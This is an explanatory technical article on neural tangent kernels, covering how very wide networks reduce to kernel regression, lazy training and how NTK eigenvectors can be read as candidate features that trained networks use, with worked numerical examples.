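# Neural tangent kernel eigenvectors and the features that trained networks use

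## Kernels, gradients and what it means for a network to use a feature

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs to a neural network are. They are similar if the same small changes to the network's weights would move its output on both. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the idea in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that a network of unlimited width, trained in the usual way, behaves like a kernel machine, a much older and simpler kind of model. Kernel machines are easier to analyze than networks because linear algebra splits their predictions into separate terms, one for each eigenvector of a table of similarities between inputs. Researchers have therefore asked whether those terms are also the features that real, finite networks rely on, and the answer depends a good deal on what "rely on" means.

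### Networks, weights and width

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of a picture, and w is a list of adjustable numbers called weights, which can run to many billions. The simplest networks pass the input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, z), and outputs the result. The neurons' outputs for a given input are called activations, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. In a classifier with two classes, f(x; w) can be a single number whose sign gives the class.

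Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on a set of labelled examples are from the labels, and gradient descent reduces this loss in many small steps. Each step involves computing the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, and then shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure doesn't specify which patterns in the data the trained network should respond to, so people have to look for them afterwards.

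### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs as a single number. There must be a way to map each input to a list of numbers, possibly infinitely long, so that k(x, x′) is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The order of the inputs therefore doesn't matter. The Gram matrix of a dataset is the table of kernel values between all pairs of its points. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) states that every Gram matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues.

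An invented example with four pictures shows what the eigenvalues and eigenvectors do.

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cat 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dog 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the matrix, gives the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. Here the list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2.2 and reflects only that all four pictures are somewhat alike. The list (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 1.4 and separates cats from dogs. The list (1, −1, 0, 0) separates the two cats, and (0, 0, 1, −1) separates the two dogs; each has eigenvalue 0.2. Large eigenvalues belong to patterns that give similar numbers to similar pictures. The table contains no labels, so the contrast between cats and dogs comes from the similarities alone.

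Kernel regression turns a kernel into a predictor. The prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points:

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + α_N k(x_N, x)

The weights α that fit the labels y exactly are α = K⁻¹y, where K is the Gram matrix. *Geometric Learning with Positively Decomposable Kernels* (2023) gives a more general version, kernel ridge regression, which adds a constant to the diagonal of K so that the fit need not follow noisy labels exactly. In the example, if cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1, the labels coincide with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 1.4, and the weights are ±1/1.4, or about ±0.71. A new picture with similarities 0.7 and 0.6 to the cats and 0.3 and 0.2 to the dogs gets a prediction of about 0.57, so the model classes it as a cat. Real labels are usually a mix of many eigenvectors, each of which contributes its own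 term to the prediction.

### The neural tangent kernel

The NTK is a kernel that comes from a network. Its ingredient is the gradient of the output, not of the loss: for an input x, the list ∇f(x; w) records how fast the output on x would change if each weight moved. The NTK is the inner product of two such lists:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

A single training step shows why the kernel can be read as a measure of similarity. If a step of gradient descent on x′ alone raises the output on x′, it moves the weights along ∇f(x′; w). To a first approximation, this changes the output on x in proportion to Θ(x, x′), so the output on x also rises if the kernel value is large and positive, and stays the same if it is zero.

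The kernel generally depends on the weights. For example, the network f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b. Its output gradient is (bx, ax), so its NTK is (a² + b²)xx′. If training moves both weights from 1 to 2, the kernel changes from 2xx′ to 8xx′. Only the scale of this kernel changes, but in larger networks the eigenvectors can change too. A network with several outputs, such as one score for each of ten classes, has one gradient per output, so its kernel returns a matrix for each pair of inputs instead of a single number.

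The empirical NTK is the kernel computed from the actual weights of a finite network, at initialisation or at any later point in training. It is random at initialisation because the weights are, and it changes as they change. The infinite-width NTK is the fixed kernel that the empirical one approaches as the layers grow wider without bound, provided that each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the previous layer's width. Jacot and colleagues proved that this limit depends on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the variance of its initial parameters, and that it stays constant through training because each neuron's activation moves less in wider networks. The limit does not depend on the labels, so its eigenvectors on a given dataset do not depend on them either.

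Jacot and colleagues also tested how closely networks of finite width match the infinite-width limit. They built networks of depth four with hidden layers of 500 or 10,000 neurons, drew ten random initialisations of each, and plotted the kernel before training and after 200 steps. The kernels of the wider networks varied less between initialisations and stayed almost fixed during training, while those of the narrower networks grew visibly. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths. The inputs lay on a circle in two dimensions and the target was a simple product, so the experiment gives little idea of how wide a network for photographs or text would have to be.

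Papers use the term "empirical NTK" differently. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, track the empirical NTK throughout training, whereas *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* uses the term only for the kernel at the end of training. That final kernel can differ considerably from a fixed, data-independent one. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports that the kernel of a trained network places related materials close together even when their compositions are very different, and that fewer than ten of its features have eigenvalues between 10⁶ and 10⁹.

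### An eigenvector as a candidate feature

For a network with one output, the Gram matrix of the NTK on N inputs has eigenvectors of length N, so each eigenvector assigns one number to each input. A feature detector also assigns a number to each input, ideally high for inputs that have some property and low for the rest. For this reason, Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, proposes that the leading eigenvectors are candidate features, and notes that a weighted sum of kernel values extends each of them to inputs outside the dataset.

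"Feature" has several meanings in this field. In mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute, it usually means a part of the network, such as a direction in activation space, that corresponds to a concept people understand. Deep learning theorists instead work with the NTK and speak of feature learning when that kernel changes during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the interpretability notion as mathematically imprecise and the theoretical one as hard to interpret. Tsilivis and Kempe use the broadest definition, in which any function from inputs to numbers is a feature. An NTK eigenvector automatically qualifies, but untrained networks have NTK eigenvectors too, so their existence is not evidence about what a trained network does.

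### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs very little from one the network classifies correctly. For images, the usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. The attacker holds the weights fixed and looks within that limit for the change that raises the loss most, typically by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. People can barely see the difference. Such attacks succeed against common networks with probability close to 1, according to Tsilivis and Kempe, and an example made to fool one model often fools others. Adversarial training also trains the network on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly.

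One explanation for adversarial examples is that images contain faint patterns that predict the label well, but that people do not notice and a tiny perturbation can reverse. A network that relied on these patterns would be accurate but fragile. This explanation concerns which features a network uses, which is why much of the work on NTK eigenvectors began with adversarial images.

### Three senses of "use"

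The statement that a network uses a feature can make a correlational claim, a claim about a kernel model, or a causal claim.

In the correlational sense, the feature tracks something that the network represents. Researchers often test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations. Lin similarly compares an eigenvector's entries with a property specified in advance, across the points of a dataset. Both methods yield associations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how probes mislead: a probe may pick up another property that accompanies the target, a flexible probe can score well on noise, and later layers may never use the information it finds.

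An experiment by Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, shows how much the information a probe can read from a network can differ from the information the network uses. They trained a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and computes activations for each patch at every layer, to count black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then copied activations from the network's run on one picture into its run on another. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing a patch's activations could change the answer from one to two, even though both the old and new patches contained an object. The experiment covered only one network and artificial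 pictures. The probes were also linear and trained on only 750 images, so the middle layers may hold more readable information than they detected. This limitation does not affect the final-layer result, because the probe did find the count there.

In the kernel-model sense, the feature is a term in a kernel machine that predicts the network's outputs. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, call this kernel machine a surrogate model. They compute a kernel from the trained network, then fit a weighted sum of kernel similarities using the network's training data. A claim that the network uses the feature is then only as good as the match between the surrogate and the network. Earlier studies often judged this match by accuracy on test data, which is a weak test because two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 images right can still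 disagree on 200 of them. Engel and colleagues instead checked whether the surrogate and the network rank the inputs in the same order by the confidence they assign to the correct class.

Even if a kernel machine matched a network's outputs perfectly, the two could still produce them by different steps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a related method, in which researchers replace a layer's activations with a reconstruction. The network's behaviour can survive the replacement even though the substitute does not reproduce the original computation. Jacot and colleagues proved that, at infinite width and with the squared-error loss, the kernel machine gives the network's average prediction over random initialisations. For finite networks, the empirical NTK hypothesis is only a conjecture. It states that kernel regression, with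 the kernel taken at the end of training, approximates the trained network. According to *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, experiments support the hypothesis in some cases, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

A network uses a feature in the causal sense if changing the feature changes what the network does, so testing for use requires an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but they may not be the whole mechanism or behave the same way on new kinds of prompt. Hu, Jiang and colleagues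 (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that an effect does not reveal what operation a component performs. The size of the effect can also mislead, because when researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, later components partly compensate.

Kernel features are hard to intervene on. An experimenter can switch off a neuron because it has a definite place in the network. An NTK eigenvector is a pattern across data points that depends on all the weights at once, so there is no obvious way to switch it off. One can alter an image to raise or lower a single kernel feature, as an adversarial perturbation might, but the altered pixels also affect everything else the network computes. Editing the weights or activations along a direction derived from the eigenvector would be a more direct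 test. Lin calls the paper's results "correlational, not causal" and lists an intervention based on the empirical NTK as future work.

In one sense, an infinitely wide network is known to use kernel features, because its average prediction is provably a sum of them. Networks trained in practice are finite, and their kernels usually change during training. No theorem shows that the eigenvectors of the initial or final kernel describe these networks. Experiments have to test whether such a network represents the features that the eigenvectors define, whether a kernel machine built from the eigenvectors reproduces the network's outputs, and whether altering those features would change its behaviour. These tests matter most for eigenvectors that predict labels well but look like noise to people. If trained networks rely on those eigenvectors, a search limited to concepts that people recognise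 will miss part of what the networks do.

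## Why a very wide network becomes a kernel machine

At any width, the NTK controls how a network's outputs change during training. In the limit of infinite width, the NTK stays constant during training, so the equation for the outputs can be solved exactly, and the solution is kernel regression.

### From the weights to the outputs

Suppose that the training set has N inputs x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, and that the network has one output. The squared loss is

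L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

The algebra is simplest for gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights move continuously:

dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; w)

Each training example pushes the weights along its own output gradient, in proportion to its current error. By the chain rule, the output on any input x then changes at the rate ∇f(x; w) · dw/dt. Substituting the equation for the weights gives

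df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The NTK has entered because every term contains the inner product of two output gradients. If f now stands for the list of outputs on the N training inputs, and Θ for their Gram matrix, the equation becomes

df/dt = −Θ(f − y)

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, state this as a lemma whose proof needs only simple differentiation. The equation holds exactly at any width. But Θ here is the empirical NTK at the current weights, so solving the equation also requires tracking the weights.

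### Why the kernel stays constant

A network with one hidden layer of m neurons shows what happens as the width grows:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x)

Here wᵣ is the list of weights leading into neuron r, initially set at random, and σ is a smooth nonlinear function. Each aᵣ is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed, so training changes only the first layer. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a moderate size, because m terms with random signs largely cancel and their sum grows only like √m.

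The gradient of the output with respect to wᵣ is (1/√m) aᵣ σ′(wᵣ · x) x, where σ′ is the slope of σ. The NTK is therefore

Θ(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (1/m) Σᵣ σ′(wᵣ · x) σ′(wᵣ · x′)

This is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as m grows.

The same factors of 1/√m explain why the kernel barely changes during training. Each neuron's gradient is of order 1/√m, so its weights move by about 1/√m, which changes its contribution to the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m. Gradient descent pushes all m neurons in directions that reduce the error, so these changes add up to about 1, which is enough to fit the labels. The curvature of σ adds a second-order term of only about 1/√m × (1/√m)² per neuron, and m of these add up to at most about 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, and ignoring constants, each neuron's weights move by 0.01 and change the output by 0.0001.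 The total output changes by 1, and curvature accounts for at most about 0.01 of that.

A very wide network is therefore almost a linear function of its weights, although it remains a nonlinear function of its input:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Researchers call the right-hand side the linearised network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* that a deep network's outputs stay within about 1/√width of the linearised network's outputs throughout training, and that the kernel changes by at most about the same amount.

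The ReLU function, max(0, z), needs a separate argument because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Its kernel changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some input. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) shows that the Gram matrix stays close to its initial value if most neurons stay on or off for the same inputs. Most neurons in a wide network do, because a neuron that moves by 1/√m can switch only if wᵣ · x started within about 1/√m of zero. When m is 10,000, this is true of roughly one neuron in a hundred.

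Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the kernel stays nearly constant because the output's curvature shrinks with width, not because the weights barely move. Whether the weights barely move depends on how movement is measured. If m weights each move by 1/√m, the straight-line distance between the initial and final weights is about 1, whatever the width. This distance cannot shrink, because the output has to move from its initial value to the label and the gradient limits how far it moves per unit of distance. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of weights, has a norm of about 1/√m, while the length of the gradient stays of order 1. In the one-layer network, each neuron curves the output separately, so the greatest curvature in any direction is that of a single neuron, whereas the gradient combines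 contributions from all of them. The paper also proves that the kernel is exactly constant if and only if the network is linear in its weights.

For deep networks, Jacot and colleagues took the layers to infinite width one at a time and assumed a smooth activation function. Arora and colleagues removed both restrictions for the kernel at initialisation. They showed that the kernel of a ReLU network with L hidden layers is close to its limit once every layer's width exceeds a bound proportional to L⁶/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε sets the permitted error.

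### The solution and its limit

With Θ constant, the equation for the outputs is linear and has the solution

f_t = y + e^(−Θt) (f₀ − y)

where f₀ is the list of initial outputs. The matrix exponential e^(−Θt) multiplies each eigenvector of Θ by e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. The initial error is a mix of eigenvectors, and each part of it decays at its own rate. For a new input x, Lee and colleagues derive

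f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θt)) (y − f₀)

where Θ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the exponential disappears as t grows, which leaves

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀)

When the initial output is zero everywhere, the trained network's output is Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y, which is kernel regression with the NTK. Otherwise the output also includes a random term, f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ f₀, which is zero on the training inputs but not elsewhere. This term averages to zero over random initialisations, which is why the theorem concerns only the average network.

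An older result shows that an untrained, infinitely wide network is a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel of this process is the average of f(x)f(x′) over random weights, and Lee and colleagues note that it also governs training if only the last layer learns. When every layer learns, the NTK governs training instead, and it uses the gradients with respect to all the weights.

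### The two-layer ReLU kernel

For the one-hidden-layer network above with ReLU, the infinite-width NTK has a simple formula. The slope σ′(wᵣ · x) is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so the kernel is x · x′ multiplied by the share of neurons that are on for both inputs. A neuron is on for x if its weights point into the half of space on x's side. The half-spaces of two inputs overlap in a wedge whose angle is π minus the angle between the inputs, out of a full turn of 2π. If the random weights favour no direction, this gives

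K(x, x′) = (1/2 − angle/2π) x · x′

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) use this kernel to predict how fast such a network learns. They assume inputs of length 1. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are then all positive as long as no two inputs are parallel.

Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, or π/3. The kernel of each input with itself is 1/2, because the angle is zero and the inner product is 1. Between the two inputs, the share of neurons that are on for both is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 and the inner product is 1/2, so the kernel value is 1/6. The Gram matrix is

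| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If the initial output is zero, a network trained on labels (1, 1) has outputs (1 − e^(−2t/3)) × (1, 1) at time t, and one trained on labels (1, −1) has outputs (1 − e^(−t/3)) × (1, −1).

| Time t | Share of labels (1, 1) fitted | Share of labels (1, −1) fitted |
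|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 28% |
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 6 | 98% | 86% |
| 12 | more than 99.9% | 98% |

The network learns to give the two inputs the same label twice as fast as it learns to tell them apart, because a step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. This helps if the labels agree and hinders if they differ. With labels (1, 0), which mix both eigenvectors equally, the output on x₂ rises to 0.125 at about t = 2.1, then falls back to zero as the slower component converges.

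The trained network's predictions on other inputs follow from the same matrix. A third input of length 1, halfway between the other two, has a kernel value of about 0.36 with each. Kernel regression predicts about 1.08 for it if the labels of the other two are (1, 1), and 0 if they are (1, −1).

Labels that are learned more slowly also require the weights to move farther. Arora and colleagues show that, for small initial weights and large width, the first-layer weights move a total distance of about √(yᵀK⁻¹y), where K is the Gram matrix. This distance is √3, or about 1.7, for labels (1, 1) and √6, or about 2.4, for labels (1, −1). It does not depend on the width, so with 10,000 neurons a typical neuron's weights move by about 0.02 in either case.

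The learning speeds depend on which layers learn. If the second layer learns too, the kernel gains another term. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives the formula. With standard normal weights in both layers, the eigenvalues in the example become about 1.47 and 0.53, so the network learns the labels (1, 1) about 2.8 times as fast as (1, −1), instead of twice as fast.

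The same pattern appears in real datasets, where the kernel has many more eigenvectors. Arora and colleagues computed the two-layer kernel for two classes of handwritten digits from MNIST and for two classes of small colour photographs from CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains an earlier observation that networks can fit random labels, but more slowly than true ones. It also means that the similarities in the kernel, which are computed without labels, already match the true classes to some extent.

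Jacot and colleagues tested the predicted speeds on a deeper network. On 512 MNIST digits, the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector was almost constant across the digits, so they trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 towards a target that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenvector. At infinite width, the output should move to such a target in a straight line, and the error should shrink exponentially. The wider networks stayed closer to this line. The narrower ones appeared to learn faster than the theory predicts, perhaps because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

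### What each assumption contributes

The squared loss makes the equation for the outputs linear. For any other loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs replaces f − y. The network can still stay close to its linearised version, but the exponential solution and the kernel regression limit generally no longer apply. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the outputs grow, so training has no natural end point and the weights keep moving. Lee and colleagues found that with this loss the linearised network could drift far from the real one late in training.

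A small learning rate makes gradient descent behave like gradient flow. Each step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. In the two-point example, η = 0.3 leaves 80% of the error along (1, 1) and 90% along (1, −1) after each step. If η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, the error along that eigenvector grows instead. This threshold is 3 in the example. Lee and colleagues require η to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. If a network trains successfully at a learning rate for which the linear equation predicts growing errors, its kernel must have changed during training.

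The factor of 1/√m is a choice, and using 1/m instead gives a different infinite-width limit, in which networks learn features. With 1/m, moving one neuron changes the output by only 1/m times the size of the move, so typical neurons have to move by an amount of order 1 before the network can fit the labels. Moves that large substantially change the neurons' slopes, and therefore the kernel.

For the kernel to stay constant during training, the output layer must be linear. Liu and colleagues took a wide network f with a constant kernel and applied a nonlinear function φ to its output. The kernel of the new network at a single input is φ′(f)² times the old one, so it changes whenever the output does, however wide the network. For example, if φ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, the kernel at that input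 falls to about 13% of its initial value. Classifiers often end in such a function, but one can usually treat it as part of the loss and compute the kernel for the output before the function is applied. A narrow layer in the middle of an otherwise wide network also generally makes the kernel change during training, even if that layer is linear. Training can still succeed in either case. Liu and colleagues constructed wide networks that gradient descent provably fits to the data although their kernels change considerably.

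The limit holds the dataset fixed while the width grows, so "wide" means wide relative to the amount of data. *Fine-Grained Analysis* proves its theorem about learning speeds for widths that grow with the seventh power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that factor alone is 10²¹, far beyond any real network. Such widths are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary, because Lee and colleagues found that a network of width 2,048 trained on 256 images closely matched its linearised version. They also found that the disagreement grows with dataset size and shrinks with width.

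### Lazy training without great width

Lazy training is training in which the weights move so little that the kernel stays almost constant. "Little" here means little compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. Chizat and colleagues, who introduced the term, give a criterion for the squared loss:

κ = (initial error) × (size of the Hessian) / (size of the gradient)²

The weights must move by roughly the initial error divided by the gradient. Multiplying this distance by the Hessian gives the change in the gradient, and dividing by the gradient again gives the relative change, κ. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1.

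Great width makes κ small by shrinking the Hessian. Chizat and colleagues show that a large output scale also makes κ small. If a network's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by a constant s increases the gradient and the Hessian by a factor of s but leaves the initial error unchanged, so κ falls by a factor of s.

Even the two-weight network f(x) = abx from the previous section can be lazy. If it starts at a = b = 1, and we subtract its initial output and multiply by s, it becomes s(ab − 1)x. If the label at x = 1 is 3, fitting it with s = 1 requires ab = 4, so both weights grow from 1 to 2 and the kernel quadruples, as before. With s = 100, fitting it requires only ab = 1.03, so both weights grow to about 1.015 and the kernel increases by 3%. Larger initial weights can have the same effect as a larger s. Doubling all the weights in a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms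 quadruples the output, so the variance of the initial weights affects how lazy training is, provided that the initial output stays small.

Liu and colleagues dispute that scale explains the standard infinite-width result. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the initial outputs and the labels are both of ordinary size and nobody multiplies the output by a large constant, so κ must be small because the Hessian shrinks. The example with φ supports them, since two networks whose weights follow the same path can differ in whether their kernels change. But the disagreement is mostly about the word "lazy", because both papers rely on the same ratio. For two-layer networks with a factor s(m) in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues bound the average κ by roughly 1/√m + 1/(m × s(m)). This bound goes to zero as the width m grows if s(m) is 1/√m, but not if it is 1/m.

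Experiments give mixed evidence on whether successful networks train lazily. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network, an image classifier whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With the squared loss, its outputs and accuracy closely matched those of its linearised version. In smaller tests, the empirical NTK at initialisation predicted the course of training better than the infinite-width NTK did, because at width n the initial kernel differs from the infinite-width one by about 1/√n, whereas training changed it by only about 1/n. The random starting weights of a finite network can therefore affect its kernel more than training does.

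Chizat and colleagues instead pushed ordinary networks into the lazy regime and found that they became worse. They trained two-layer networks to imitate a small network with three hidden neurons on inputs with 100 dimensions. As the width grew, the test error stayed close to zero with the 1/m factor, but the lazy networks with the 1/√m factor generalised poorly. On CIFAR-10, they compared widened versions of two standard image classifiers with and without a very large output scale:

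| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did not even fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear model, in which some eigenvalues are so much smaller than others that gradient descent makes almost no progress along their eigenvectors. The table therefore understates what a fixed kernel can do. In *On Exact Computation*, Arora and colleagues avoided this problem. They computed the infinite-width kernel of an 11-layer convolutional network and solved the kernel regression directly. The kernel reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five or six percentage points below the corresponding finite network trained without extras such as data augmentation. A kernel fixed before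 training can account for most of a plain convolutional network's accuracy on this dataset, but the best standard networks in the table did considerably better.

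## How an eigenvector becomes a feature

An NTK eigenvector has one entry for each training input, but a weighted sum of kernel values extends it to new inputs. The kernel regression prediction is the sum of these extended eigenvectors, each weighted by how well it matches the labels.

### The kernel-feature formula

If the initial output is zero, a fully trained network of infinite width predicts f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y. Let v₁, …, v_N be the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be their eigenvalues. The inverse matrix has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1/λᵢ. Tsilivis and Kempe use this to split the prediction into N terms, the kernel features:

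f(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀ y

The factor vᵢᵀy, called the label projection, is a number that measures how much of the label pattern lies along vᵢ. The other factor, λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ, doesn't depend on the labels. It is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs, where the weights are the entries of vᵢ divided by λᵢ. On a training input it equals the matching entry of vᵢ, because multiplying vᵢ by the Gram matrix gives λᵢvᵢ and the λᵢ cancels. It therefore extends the eigenvector to every possible input.

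The two-layer ReLU kernel from the previous section gives a small example. The two training inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 60 degrees apart, and their kernel matrix has eigenvalue 2/3 for (1, 1) and 1/3 for (1, −1). Suppose the labels are (1, 0) and a new input lies 30 degrees from x₁ and 90 degrees from x₂. The new input's kernel value is about 0.36 with x₁ and 0 with x₂.

| | x₁ | x₂ | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
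| Term from (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Term from (1, −1) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.54 |
| Prediction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The terms are equally large on the training inputs, but on the new input the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue contributes twice as much.

Reversing the sign of vᵢ leaves fᵢ unchanged, because vᵢ appears twice in the formula. The labels therefore determine which class a positive value indicates. Tsilivis and Kempe test each feature as a classifier by itself. With two classes, this test uses only the sign of fᵢ(x), so an accurate feature can still contribute little to the prediction.

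### What the eigenvalue does

The eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns a term. At time t, the prediction contains (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) fᵢ(x), so a network stopped early has learned most of each term with a large eigenvalue and little of each term with a very small one. Jacot and colleagues give this as a theoretical reason for early stopping. Stopping early helps if the small-eigenvalue terms mostly fit noise. A ridge penalty ρ, the constant that kernel ridge regression adds to the diagonal of the Gram matrix, has a similar effect because it multiplies each term by λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ). In the two-point example, ρ = 1/3 keeps 67% of the term from (1, 1) and 50% of the term from (1, −1).

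Without a penalty, both factors approach 1 as training continues, so each term of the fully fitted model equals vᵢvᵢᵀy on the training inputs, regardless of its eigenvalue. If the labels in the example are (1, −1), their projection onto the top eigenvector (1, 1) is zero. That eigenvector therefore contributes nothing to the prediction on any input at any time in training, and the entire prediction comes from the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue.

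A large eigenvalue alone is therefore not evidence that a feature contributes much. Lin motivates the study of leading eigenvectors by arguing that, if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a kernel that keeps only their eigenvectors should give nearly the same predictions. That follows only if the labels also lie mostly along those eigenvectors. In the example with labels (1, −1), keeping only the top eigenvector would make every prediction zero. The label projections are easy to compute, so a study can report them alongside the eigenvalues.

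Eigenvalues can also affect the final prediction when a model cannot fit every label exactly. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied why networks rely on shortcuts, such as the water behind most waterbirds in the training pictures. They analysed a linear network trained on clustered data, where each cluster has the label +1 or −1. If the cluster means are at right angles and have length 1, the trained network's output at the centre of a cluster is π/(π + σ²) times the cluster's label, where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With σ² = 0.1, this factor is 0.9 for a cluster with 90% of the data and 0.5 for one with 10%.

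The larger cluster's direction also has the larger eigenvalue. The variance acts like a ridge penalty because no single linear function can correctly label every point in the scattered clusters. If the variance is zero, both fractions are 1 and the imbalance disappears. Lim and colleagues note that their result describes the best linear function for the data, so it does not require lazy training.

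### Symmetry, Fourier waves and spectral bias

Symmetries in the data and the architecture can determine the shape of the eigenvectors. Take six inputs evenly spaced around a circle, with the same ReLU kernel. The kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so rotating the circle by 60 degrees moves each input to the next position without changing the Gram matrix. A rotated wave has the same frequency as before and only a different phase. Because the matrix treats all positions alike, it cannot turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of another, and its eigenvectors are therefore Fourier waves:

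| Full waves around the circle | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 2/3 |
| 1 | One sine and one cosine | 3/4 |
| 2 | One sine and one cosine | 5/12 |
| 3 | Alternating +1 and −1 | 0 |

The zero eigenvalue means this network cannot learn the alternating pattern at all in the kernel regime. The earlier result about positive eigenvalues doesn't apply here, because it excludes parallel inputs and each input here has another directly opposite it.

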